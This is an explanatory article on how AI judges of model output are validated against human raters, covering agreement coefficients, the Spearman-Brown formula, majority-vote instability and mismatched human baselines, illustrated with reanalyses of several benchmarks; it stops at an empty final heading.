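# Whose Judgments Count as Ground Truth When AI Evaluators Are Validated Against People

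## How an AI judge is checked against human raters

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models in place of a person. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot answers better than the old one can put the same question to both and have a judge pick the better answer. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for "large language model". The judge follows a written prompt that names the qualities to look for. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical ones. Because judges make mistakes, developers also collect human ratings of some of the same outputs, treat those ratings as correct, and report how often the judge agrees with them.

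*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for an AI judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it is also given a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used a judge because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because an open-ended question has no answer key that a program could match. Older automatic metrics count the words an output shares with a reference text, which works badly when many different answers are good. A judge also writes out a reason for each verdict.

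### Where the 80% claim comes from

The same 2023 study established the claim that AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-Bench, and had six chatbots answer them. GPT-4 and 58 human raters then compared the answers in pairs, with the humans casting about 3,000 votes. The raters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

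Those percentages leave out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. With ties counted, the figures are 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% when one was far better, so a validation with many lopsided pairs will inflate the figure. The raters' votes were also not very firm. When raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its verdict, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

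AI judges have spread quickly since 2023. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of papers used a judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over those six years, so judges are now more common. After adjustment for task, year and venue, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so judges have not simply replaced human raters.

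Of the 679 papers that used an AI judge, 254 (37.4%) checked it against people. The abstract's figure of "fewer than 8%" comes from dividing those 254 by all 3,334 papers, most of which had no judge to validate. Among papers from 2025, 16% reported such a check, or roughly one in three of those that used a judge. More than 60% of all judge-based papers reported no human check, though many could have done one with the ratings they had. 179 papers used both a judge and human raters but never compared the two, and three quarters of these had rated at least one quality by both methods. The counts are approximate, since two annotators who read the same paper agreed only 75.6% of the time on whether it contained such a comparison.

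### The steps of a validation

A validation begins with a sample of items to rate, such as single responses or pairs of responses. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, sampled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the prompt. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appellate legal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 random cases. Researchers seldom explain why they chose their sample size, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out.

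Raters then score the items, usually with the same rubric the judge receives. When several people rate an item, researchers normally merge their ratings into one pooled label, which they treat as the right answer. *SciIntBench* used the majority verdict of three raters. *iRULER* (2026), a study of feedback on writing, averaged the scores of two English tutors and called the result a ground-truth score. However, only 24 of the 96 essays were read by both tutors, so the score for each of the other 72 was one tutor's rating.

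Next the judge rates the same items, and the researchers compute its agreement with the labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority verdict on 90.8% of the *SciIntBench* items. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 91.5%, but that figure covers only the 973 items for which it returned a usable answer.

Finally, the researchers decide whether the agreement figure is high enough. Some use a verbal scale. *AppellateGen* describes a coefficient of 0.452 as "substantial agreement", though the most widely used scale, by Landis and Koch, would class it as moderate. Others compare how well the judge agrees with the raters to how well the raters agree with each other. This is more informative, provided both measurements use the same kind of label. A judge compared with a pooled label has an easier target than a rater compared with one other rater, because pooling cancels part of the individual error.

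Once the judge has passed, it usually scores everything else without further use of the human ratings. A weak result is harder to act on. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users evaluate language models, the judge's scores correlated with the mean of three raters at 0.575 for an image-generation task, 0.171 for an outreach task and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. The acronym rubric asked raters how funny they personally found each entry, so the low correlation could mean that the judge was poor or that the three raters had different senses of humour.

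### What the agreement coefficients measure

Percent agreement, also called exact match, is the share of items on which judge and human label coincide. Its weakness is that two parties can coincide often without either telling good items from bad. Suppose raters label 100 responses as safe or unsafe, and find 5 unsafe. A judge also flags 5, but the wrong ones:

| | Raters: safe | Raters: unsafe | Total |
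|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: safe | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Judge: unsafe | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Agreement is 90%, and the judge has missed every unsafe response. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by asking how much agreement would arise if the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given the totals. Both would choose "safe" by chance with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and "unsafe" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so pₑ = 0.905. This gives κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge does slightly worse than random labels with the same totals.

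Kappa can understate a judge's quality when the human labels barely vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports an extreme case in RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The standard loading script put the better answer first in every pair, so the correct label was always "A". The agreement expected by chance then equals the observed agreement whatever the judge does, and κ was 0 for good and bad judges alike. Shuffling the order raised κ for the same judges to between 0.62 and 0.90.

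Krippendorff's alpha is similar to κ but is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. With two raters and unordered categories, its value is close to κ.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from raters and noise. Its versions differ in whether the result drops when a rater scores everything a point too low, and in whether it describes a single rater's scores or the average of a group. A value of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

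Studies also report ordinary correlations, which do not change when every score shifts by the same amount. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and outputs from Claude models 0.16 points above. A correlation within either family would not reveal these shifts, though they matter when comparing the two families.

How closely a judge appears to agree with human raters depends on the coefficient used. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers. Measured against the MT-Bench votes, the judges had exact-match scores between 79% and 85% but κ between 0.38 and 0.51, a gap of 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.70, not about 0.5. Ties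 probably account for much of the remaining drop, since the exact-match figure leaves out items that raters called ties and κ apparently includes them.

### A typical case

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of chatbot behaviours that may foster unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a given response breaks a given rule. To check the judge, six annotators working in three pairs labelled 90 responses, so that every response had two human labels. The researchers compared the judge with each annotator separately instead of pooling the labels, so judge–human agreement can be compared fairly with human–human agreement. They later ran a second study with 20 responses for each of nine rules.

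| | Responses | Judge with annotator | Annotator with annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 90 | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| Second study | 180 | 82.2%, κ = 0.65 | 86.7%, κ = 0.73 |
| Flattery rule only (second study) | 20 | 70.0%, κ = 0.44 | 90.0%, κ = 0.76 |

The first row is about as good as such results get, but it is fragile. If two more of the 90 human pairs had disagreed, the gap between the judge and people would have vanished, and a few more disagreements would have put the judge ahead. In the second study, which is twice the size, the judge is further behind. The flattery row shows how an average can hide a rule on which people agree with each other but not with the judge, though that figure is rough because it comes from only 20 responses.

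The annotators belonged to the authors' own research group, and the authors had already revised the rubrics until the judge's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. The agreement is therefore good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 applies the rules as that group understands them. Psychologists advised on the rules but did not label the responses, and neither did the lonely or distressed users the rules are meant to protect.

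### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity are easy to confuse, but highly repeatable ratings can still measure the wrong thing. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would reappear if the rating were repeated under equally acceptable conditions, such as on another day or with a different rater of the same kind. Validity is the degree to which the ratings measure the intended quality, which measurement theorists call the construct.

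Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave almost identical verdicts when they ran it again on the same pairs. Its test–retest reliability was 0.992, the highest of the judges they tested for it. But when they showed it each pair in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position equally often, so the model's consistent verdicts partly reflected a preference for one position.

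Human raters can fail in the same way. If they all reward a confident tone when the rubric asks for accuracy, they will agree with one another and with a judge that has the same bias, so every agreement coefficient will be high. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* makes the general point that high agreement does not show that the judge and the people are rating the same construct.

A judge's agreement with people on one construct also doesn't carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record whether an answer is objectively correct. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues' annotators read by hand, judges correlated moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. Validating a judge on overall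 quality is therefore weak evidence that it can score anything narrower.

### What "human" means in a validation

If human ratings define the right answer, whoever designs the validation makes three choices that partly determine the result before the judge runs.

One consideration is the number of human raters. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a median of two human evaluators per study, or three among the studies that used any. The total number of raters can also be misleading, because the number per item determines how much one person's quirks can affect a label. *EUDAIMONIA* had six annotators, but only two rated each response.

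Checking an AI judge against human raters also involves choosing which people to use. The rater pool, meaning those who supplied the ratings, is often whoever was available. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), it consisted of the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English reading. The target population, meaning those whose judgment the validation is meant to represent, may be patients, programmers or the public of a whole country. No agreement coefficient measures how much the rater pool differs from the target population.

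Finally, the raters differ in how well they know the material. Tutors marked the *iRULER* essays and legal experts reviewed the *AppellateGen* cases, so their expertise matched what they were judging. The match is looser in MT-Bench, where the questions span eight categories, including roleplay, mathematics, coding and the humanities, and each rater received at least 20 questions at random. The same graduate student could be an expert on one question and a layperson on the next, and both votes counted toward the 81%.

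## How many raters a stable label needs

Validations often rely on two or three raters per item. A pooled label is stable if a second group of the same size, from the same rater pool, would produce nearly the same label. Otherwise an AI judge's agreement with the label depends partly on which raters happened to be available. In 1910, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for how much more reliable a test becomes as it gets longer. The same formula applies when an item gets more raters.

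### Deriving the Spearman-Brown formula

The derivation treats each rating X as the sum of a value T, which belongs to the item and is the same for every rater, and an error e, which differs from rater to rater:

X = T + e

*How many days are needed?*, a study of activity trackers, uses the same model with people in place of items and repeated measurements in place of raters. The errors average out to zero, have the same variance everywhere, and are unrelated to T and to one another. If σ_T² is the variance of the item values and σ_e² the variance of the errors, single-rater reliability is σ_T² as a share of the total variance:

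ρ₁ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²)

This is also the expected correlation between two raters who score the same items, because their ratings share only T.

Now suppose k people rate each item and the researchers take the mean. Averaging leaves T unchanged, since it is the same in every rating. The errors partly cancel, and because they are independent, the variance of their mean is σ_e²/k. The reliability of the pooled label is therefore

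ρₖ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²/k)

Dividing the top and bottom by the total variance turns σ_T² into ρ₁ and σ_e² into 1 − ρ₁. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

| Raters per item (k) | ρₖ when ρ₁ = 0.3 | ρₖ when ρ₁ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The first few raters improve reliability most. When ρ₁ is 0.3, going from one rater to three raises reliability from 0.30 to 0.56, while going from five to ten adds only 0.13. With three raters, 44% of the variation in the label is still error.

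Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability ρ, rounded up:

k = ρ(1 − ρ₁) / (ρ₁(1 − ρ))

For a target of 0.8, this comes to 10 raters when ρ₁ is 0.3 and 3 raters when it is 0.6. For a target of 0.9, it comes to 21 and 6 raters, respectively.

Values near 0.3 are realistic when the quality being rated is a matter of judgment. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the reasons that forecasters gave for their predictions. Across 850 pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same explanations, the average correlation was 0.33. The mean of two such raters' scores would have a reliability of only about 0.5.

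The number of raters needed can also differ greatly between versions of one task. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how to represent meaning, collected between 8 and 20 human ratings per item and used the formula to predict the reliability of other numbers of raters. A reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters when they saw an item out of context, but 25 to 29 when they saw it in context. These figures correspond to a ρ₁ of about 0.39 out of context and 0.25 in context.

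### The WordSim-353 replications

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula against real replications. They used WordSim-353, which contains 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers test software against only the mean of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They drew k ratings per pair from each set, averaged them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two lists of means. Alpha rose from 0.574 with one rating per pair to 0.940 with 13.

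Putting 0.574 into the formula gives 0.946 for 13 raters, very close to the measured value. In a harder test, Wong and Paritosh estimated ρ₁ from only two ratings per pair. The predicted curve still followed the measured one up to 13 raters, where direct measurement takes 26 ratings per pair. A team can therefore collect two ratings per item, predict the reliability of a larger dataset, and decide how many more ratings to buy from the same pool.

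Papers that pool their ratings often report only the agreement between individual raters, which understates the quality of the data. A reader who saw only the single-rater figure of 0.574 might reject WordSim-353, although its labels are highly repeatable. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the k-rater reliability as well, because it describes the labels that other people will use. Single-rater reliability describes the labelling process, including how clear the instructions are and how much the raters differ.

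One objection to pooling is that a team could buy more ratings instead of fixing vague instructions. Reporting ρ₁, the reliability of a single rating, alongside the pooled label's reliability also answers this objection, because readers would still see the low ρ₁ even though the pooled label had become more reliable. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether verbal scales such as Landis and Koch's should apply to pooled labels.

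### Setting the number of raters in advance

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used the formula to choose the number of raters before its main data collection. The benchmark gives an AI agent a canvas with a starting shape, such as a stray curve, and asks it to make the most original drawing it can. Crowdworkers then rate the drawing from 1 to 5 on how creative it is and on whether it shows something recognizable.

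The researchers wanted a reliability of at least 0.75, a common threshold for "good". For that target, the number of raters is 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, rounded up. They didn't know ρ₁ for their questions and raters, so they ran a pilot with 30 drawings. Since so few drawings give only a rough estimate, they based the decision on the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

| | Pilot estimate of ρ₁ | Raters needed | Lower bound of ρ₁ | Raters needed |
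|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.33 | 7 | 0.21 | 12 |
| Recognizability | 0.42 | 5 | 0.29 | 8 |

They chose the largest number, 12 raters per drawing, for both questions. With 3,000 drawings, this came to 72,000 ratings, compared with 42,000 if they had used seven raters per drawing.

The extra ratings were necessary. In the full study, the mean of 12 creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which implies a ρ₁ of about 0.25, well below the pilot's 0.33. With seven raters, reliability would have been about 0.70, below the target. The two ρ₁ values are only roughly comparable, because the pilot coefficient counted differences in raters' strictness as error and the final one did not. But this should have made the final value higher, so it can't explain the drop.

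### Majority votes

The formula applies to means, but many validations use a majority vote, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent coefficient for majority labels. The formula does cover the share of raters who choose answer A, because that share is a mean of ones and zeros. Converting the share into a label discards the margin, so votes of 13 to 12 and 25 to 0 both produce the label "A".

Suppose 55% of the target population prefers answer A to answer B. A random three-person panel returns A if all three members prefer it, or exactly two do:

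0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

The same calculation for other cases gives the probability that the majority picks A:

| Share of the population preferring A | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 69% |
| 65% | 72% | 76% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | over 99% |

Three raters are adequate when 80% of people agree on a label, but when only 55% agree, the "gold" label is close to random. Two independent panels of three would give such an item the same label only 51% of the time. A judge that always chose the label most people prefer would match the three-person label on 57% of such items, barely better than guessing.

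If 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B, about 270 raters are needed for the majority to pick A 95% of the time. Proving that the preference exists takes more judgments. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, puts the number at roughly 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from an even split, assuming a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. For this split, δ is 0.05, which gives about 1,050 judgments.

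Lee was concerned with comparisons between whole models, and such close contests are not rare there either. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes were within ten percentage points of an even split. But researchers comparing models can spread the judgments over many items, so they don't need hundreds of raters per item.

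Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured how often a narrow majority label changes when many more people rate the item. They used SNLI and MNLI, two datasets in which raters decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers selected items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. The majority label changed on 25% of the 1,514 SNLI items and 32% of the 1,599 MNLI items. These changes affected only 4% and 5% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each, but those shares are minimums because the researchers did not relabel items with clearer majorities.

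Chance probably doesn't fully explain those reversals. One text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters thought the statement followed, but 93 of the 100 later raters chose "neither". If 7% of people think it follows, a panel of five would include at least three of them about once in 300 tries. A dataset this large will contain some such flukes, but the two groups may also have understood the instructions differently.

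A single rater's label is even less stable. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new labels for each of 225 items in which raters judged whether a picture supports a sentence. The new majority matched the original single label on 83% of the items first labelled as contradictions, 69% of those labelled as supported, and 71% of those labelled as neutral. Some of the mismatches may reflect plain mistakes in the original labels rather than close calls.

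Panels with an even number of raters can also tie. MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, has ratings from two crowdworkers and two experts per comparison. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the expert label for half the items depends on the researcher's tie-breaking rule. Most rules made little difference to how similarly the experts and the crowdworkers ranked the six models. However, a hypothetical rule that preferred answer A to a tie and a tie to answer B cut the rank correlation to 0.467, where 1 means an identical order. The reverse rule did not have this effect, because the labels leaned towards B overall and a rule favouring A distorted them more.

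Close votes can also change which system comes out ahead. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that leaving out one rater can flip any label decided by a single vote. If two systems have similar scores, a few flips can swap their ranks. They instead estimate each rater's typical mistakes and the probability of each possible quality level for an item, and then give the system partial credit. This method assumes that every item has a hidden correct rating that raters report imperfectly, which suits a factual question better than a preference on which the population is split 55 to 45. For preferences, it is simpler to keep the share of votes as the label.

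### When more raters do not help

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the raters all rate the same construct, that their errors are independent, and that they are exchangeable, meaning that any rater could be replaced by another from the same pool without changing what the label represents.

Sometimes no such replacement exists. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of two students whom a researcher has trained to judge how aggressive young children are. The researcher could train more students, so it makes sense to predict how reliable ten of them would be. If the raters have to be the child's parents, there are no more to recruit and the prediction has no meaning. The same applies if researchers ask a patient whether a chatbot's answer addressed that patient's own worry.

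Raters are also not exchangeable when those from different groups disagree systematically. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, argue that human ratings of emotional-support conversations cannot serve as a stable standard. One of their reasons is that agreement between raters stays low even with 100 ratings per item. That alone is not a good reason, because collecting more ratings makes the mean more reliable but does not make individual raters agree. At the correlation they report between raters, about 0.45, the mean of ten ratings would have a reliability of 0.89.

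Their stronger point is that the disagreement is related to raters' identity and culture. Adding ten raters from one group will reduce the error from individual raters but not the difference between that group and another.

The requirement that raters judge a single construct is less strict than textbooks suggest. The usual derivation of the Spearman–Brown formula assumes parallel measurements, which here means raters who respond to the same quality with equally large errors. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, proved that random sampling can replace this condition. If the parts of a test are a random sample from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, even when the parts measure different things.

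The proof concerns long tests, and the formula is less dependable for short ones. In Ellis and Sijtsma's simulations, predictions for lengthened tests were up to 0.12 too high when the questions covered five unrelated abilities, compared with at most 0.02 when they covered one. Here raters take the place of test questions, so if some reward accuracy and others a friendly tone, a small pilot may overstate the reliability of the full dataset. The mean rating will also settle on a mixture of accuracy and tone that may not match any quality in the rubric.

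Independent errors are the most important assumption for judging what a high ρₖ means. Raters who discuss an item before scoring it can pass on their mistakes to each other. They can also make the same mistake separately, as when they all reward a confident tone. Averaging cannot remove an error that every rater makes. To include such errors, the model needs another term, b, for the part of the error that all raters share on a given item:

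X = T + b + e

Suppose the intended quality accounts for 30% of the variance in single ratings, the shared error for another 30%, and individual error for 40%, and that the three are uncorrelated. Two raters now share both T and b, so their ratings correlate at 0.6. The formula gives a reliability of 0.94 for ten raters, and a second panel of ten from the same pool would produce almost the same labels. But the intended quality accounts for only 47% of the variance in those labels (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.04)). With unlimited raters, the share would rise to just 50%.

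In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found what looks like a shared error of this kind in ratings of text summaries. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source document supports every sentence in it, but the researchers suspected that people accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human label for the whole summary with both the average and the minimum of the sentence scores. A rater who applied the usual definition would follow the minimum, because one unsupported sentence is enough to fail a summary.

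On two of the four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models, and on the other two this held for three of the five. Model errors could produce this pattern, since one false alarm changes a minimum more than an average, so the researchers checked sentences by hand. In AggreFact-Other, one of the two benchmarks with the clearest pattern, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. An annotator reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. The sample is small, but it shows that some of the labels are wrong by the benchmark's own definition.

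Zhang and colleagues point out that when automatic evaluators are validated against labels that reward mostly correct summaries, one that averages over sentences can agree with people more often than one that applies the strict rule. If the developers hired more raters who judged the same way, ρₖ would rise and the stricter evaluator would still look worse.

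## Why a judge can seem to agree with people better than people do

A pooled label is easier to agree with than an individual rater's label, so a judge can agree with the pooled label at least as well as raters agree with each other, even if it is worse than a typical rater. Many researchers conclude from this mismatched comparison that the judge is as good as a person.

### How noise lowers agreement

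Random error in either of two sets of scores lowers the correlation between them, which psychologists call attenuation. Let T be the average rating an item would get from an unlimited number of raters in the pool, and let r be the judge's correlation with T. A single rater's scores correlate with T at √ρ₁, because ρ₁ is the share of their variance that comes from T. The mean of k raters correlates with T at √ρₖ, where ρₖ comes from the Spearman-Brown formula. If two sets of scores have nothing in common except T, their correlation is the product of their separate correlations with T:

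- judge with pooled label: r√ρₖ
- one human with the pooled label of k others: √(ρ₁ρₖ)
- human with human: ρ₁

Suppose ρ₁ is 0.3 and the judge's r is 0.5. A single rater correlates with T at √0.3, or 0.55, so the judge is slightly worse than one person. The result of the validation nevertheless depends on how many ratings the researchers pool:

| Raters pooled | Judge with pooled label | One human with pooled label | Human with human |
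|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With ten raters, the judge scores 0.45 against the pooled label, while a person scored against the same label would reach 0.49. The judge appears to beat people easily when its score is compared with the human–human figure of 0.30 instead. Researchers can measure the matched human baseline, here 0.49, by holding out one rater at a time and comparing that rater with the pooled label of the rest.

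The judge is closer to T than a single rater is only if r is above √ρ₁, which is 0.55 in this example. In the mismatched comparison with ten raters, however, the judge scores higher than a single rater whenever r is above ρ₁/√ρₖ, or 0.33. A judge with r between 0.33 and 0.55 will therefore look better than a single rater even though it is further from T.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by not pooling, as Huang and colleagues did. A judge's correlation with a single rater is r√ρ₁, which exceeds ρ₁ under the same condition, r > √ρ₁.

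### The wrong ceiling

The mismatch still appears in recent work. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the judge's correlation with the mean of three raters averaged 0.301 over three tasks, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.298. The researchers concluded that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and called human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge.

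The actual ceiling is √ρₖ, the score of a judge that predicts T perfectly. For three raters who correlate at 0.298, it is about 0.75. The formulas also give the score to expect from a fourth rater of the same kind:

| Task | Rater with rater | Judge with mean of three | Fourth rater with mean of three (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generation | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Outreach message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
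| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |

The judge did at least as well as a person would on images, but about half as well or less on the other two tasks. The researchers attributed the low correlations to the subjectivity of those tasks. But the expected correlations already account for disagreement among the raters, so subjectivity alone does not explain the shortfall. With 54 submissions per task, each of the judge's correlations could be off by 0.2 or more, which is too imprecise to establish how good the judge is.

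*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes the same comparison with labels pooled from five experts. The judge's κ with the pooled label was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three qualities, all within the range of κ between pairs of experts. On validity, the pairs ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, so the judge only equalled the lowest pair, even though a pooled label is easier to agree with than a single expert's. An expert scored against the pooled label of the other four would probably have done better.

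### Three software engineering benchmarks

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much the choice of human baseline matters. They reanalysed three studies of AI judges in software engineering, using the judge that each study had reported as the best:

- GPT-4-turbo rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. Three people rated each summary.
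- GPT-4 rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six volunteers rated how well each message explained what had changed and why.
- Mistral Large rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, which nine computer science students had also rated.

He and colleagues used the median human rating as the pooled label and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. For each quality, they calculated three gaps between humans and the judge. The raw gap is the agreement among individual raters minus the judge's agreement with the pooled label, as in the mismatched comparison. The matched gap replaces the agreement among individual raters with the agreement between each held-out rater and the median of the others. The pairwise gap compares agreement in human–human pairs with agreement in judge–human pairs, without pooling. A positive gap means that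 agreement is higher for the humans than for the judge.

| | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content adequacy | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Java summaries: fluency | +0.27 | +0.30 | +0.31 |
| Python summaries: content adequacy | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.20 |
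| Python summaries: fluency | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Commit messages: what changed | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Commit messages: why | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Code readability | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

The judge is ahead in two of the nine comparisons by the raw gap, but behind in both by the matched gap. All the original judges therefore score below the matched baseline overall, though the difference is not statistically significant for readability and is tiny for explaining why a change was made. The original commit-message study compared GPT-4's correlation with the mean of six raters to the correlations between pairs of raters, and took the similar figures as evidence of comparable performance.

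The size of the correction depends on how many people rated each item and how much they disagreed. It is small for the code summaries, where a held-out rater is compared with the median of only two others. It is largest for readability, where the raters agreed with each other at only 0.23 but a held-out rater agreed with the median of the other eight at 0.40. The attenuation formula also predicts 0.40, although it was derived for correlations and means rather than alpha and medians. For the commit messages it predicts 0.70 and 0.80, and He and colleagues measured 0.65 and 0.78.

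### Contested items

Judges look best on the items people dispute most. He and colleagues sorted the items by how much the raters disagreed. On the summaries where all three raters gave different scores for content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while agreement among the raters was close to zero. Even the matched gap was −0.43 for both languages, which makes the judge look far better than a person at resolving difficult cases.

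Much of this lead comes from how the items were selected. Suppose three people rate a summary 1, 3 and 5. The person who chose 1 is compared with the median of the other two, which is 4, and misses by three points. The person who chose 5 also misses by three. The summary counts as contested because these three ratings are far apart, so the raters are bound to do badly on it. The judge's rating played no part in the selection, so the judge doesn't have this disadvantage, and neither would a fourth person.

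To test this, He and colleagues used a human as the judge. They held out one of the three raters, called a summary contested if the other two disagreed, and scored the held-out rater against those two. This human judge also appeared to beat people, with a matched gap of −0.48 for Java and −0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's gaps were −0.26 and −0.30. Its lead was smaller than the one an ordinary rater gets from the selection alone, so the contested summaries are no evidence that it judges better than people do.

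On contested commit messages, more of GPT-4's apparent lead comes from measuring it and the raters against different baselines. For explaining why a change was made, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at 0.63, while the raters agreed with one another at 0.40. A held-out rater agreed with the pooled label at 0.57, which reduced the lead from 0.24 to a non-significant 0.06. The lead fell to 0.03 when three of the six raters chose the contested messages and the other three supplied the ratings. The pairwise comparison still gave GPT-4 a small, significant lead of 0.07, but it did not control for how the messages were selected.

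Selection also works in the opposite direction. If researchers keep only the items on which all raters agree, human agreement is automatically perfect and every judge looks worse than people. He and colleagues tested this effect on the commit messages by selecting items on which five raters agreed and then scoring the sixth. Human agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why, but GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

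### Newer models and multi-agent judges

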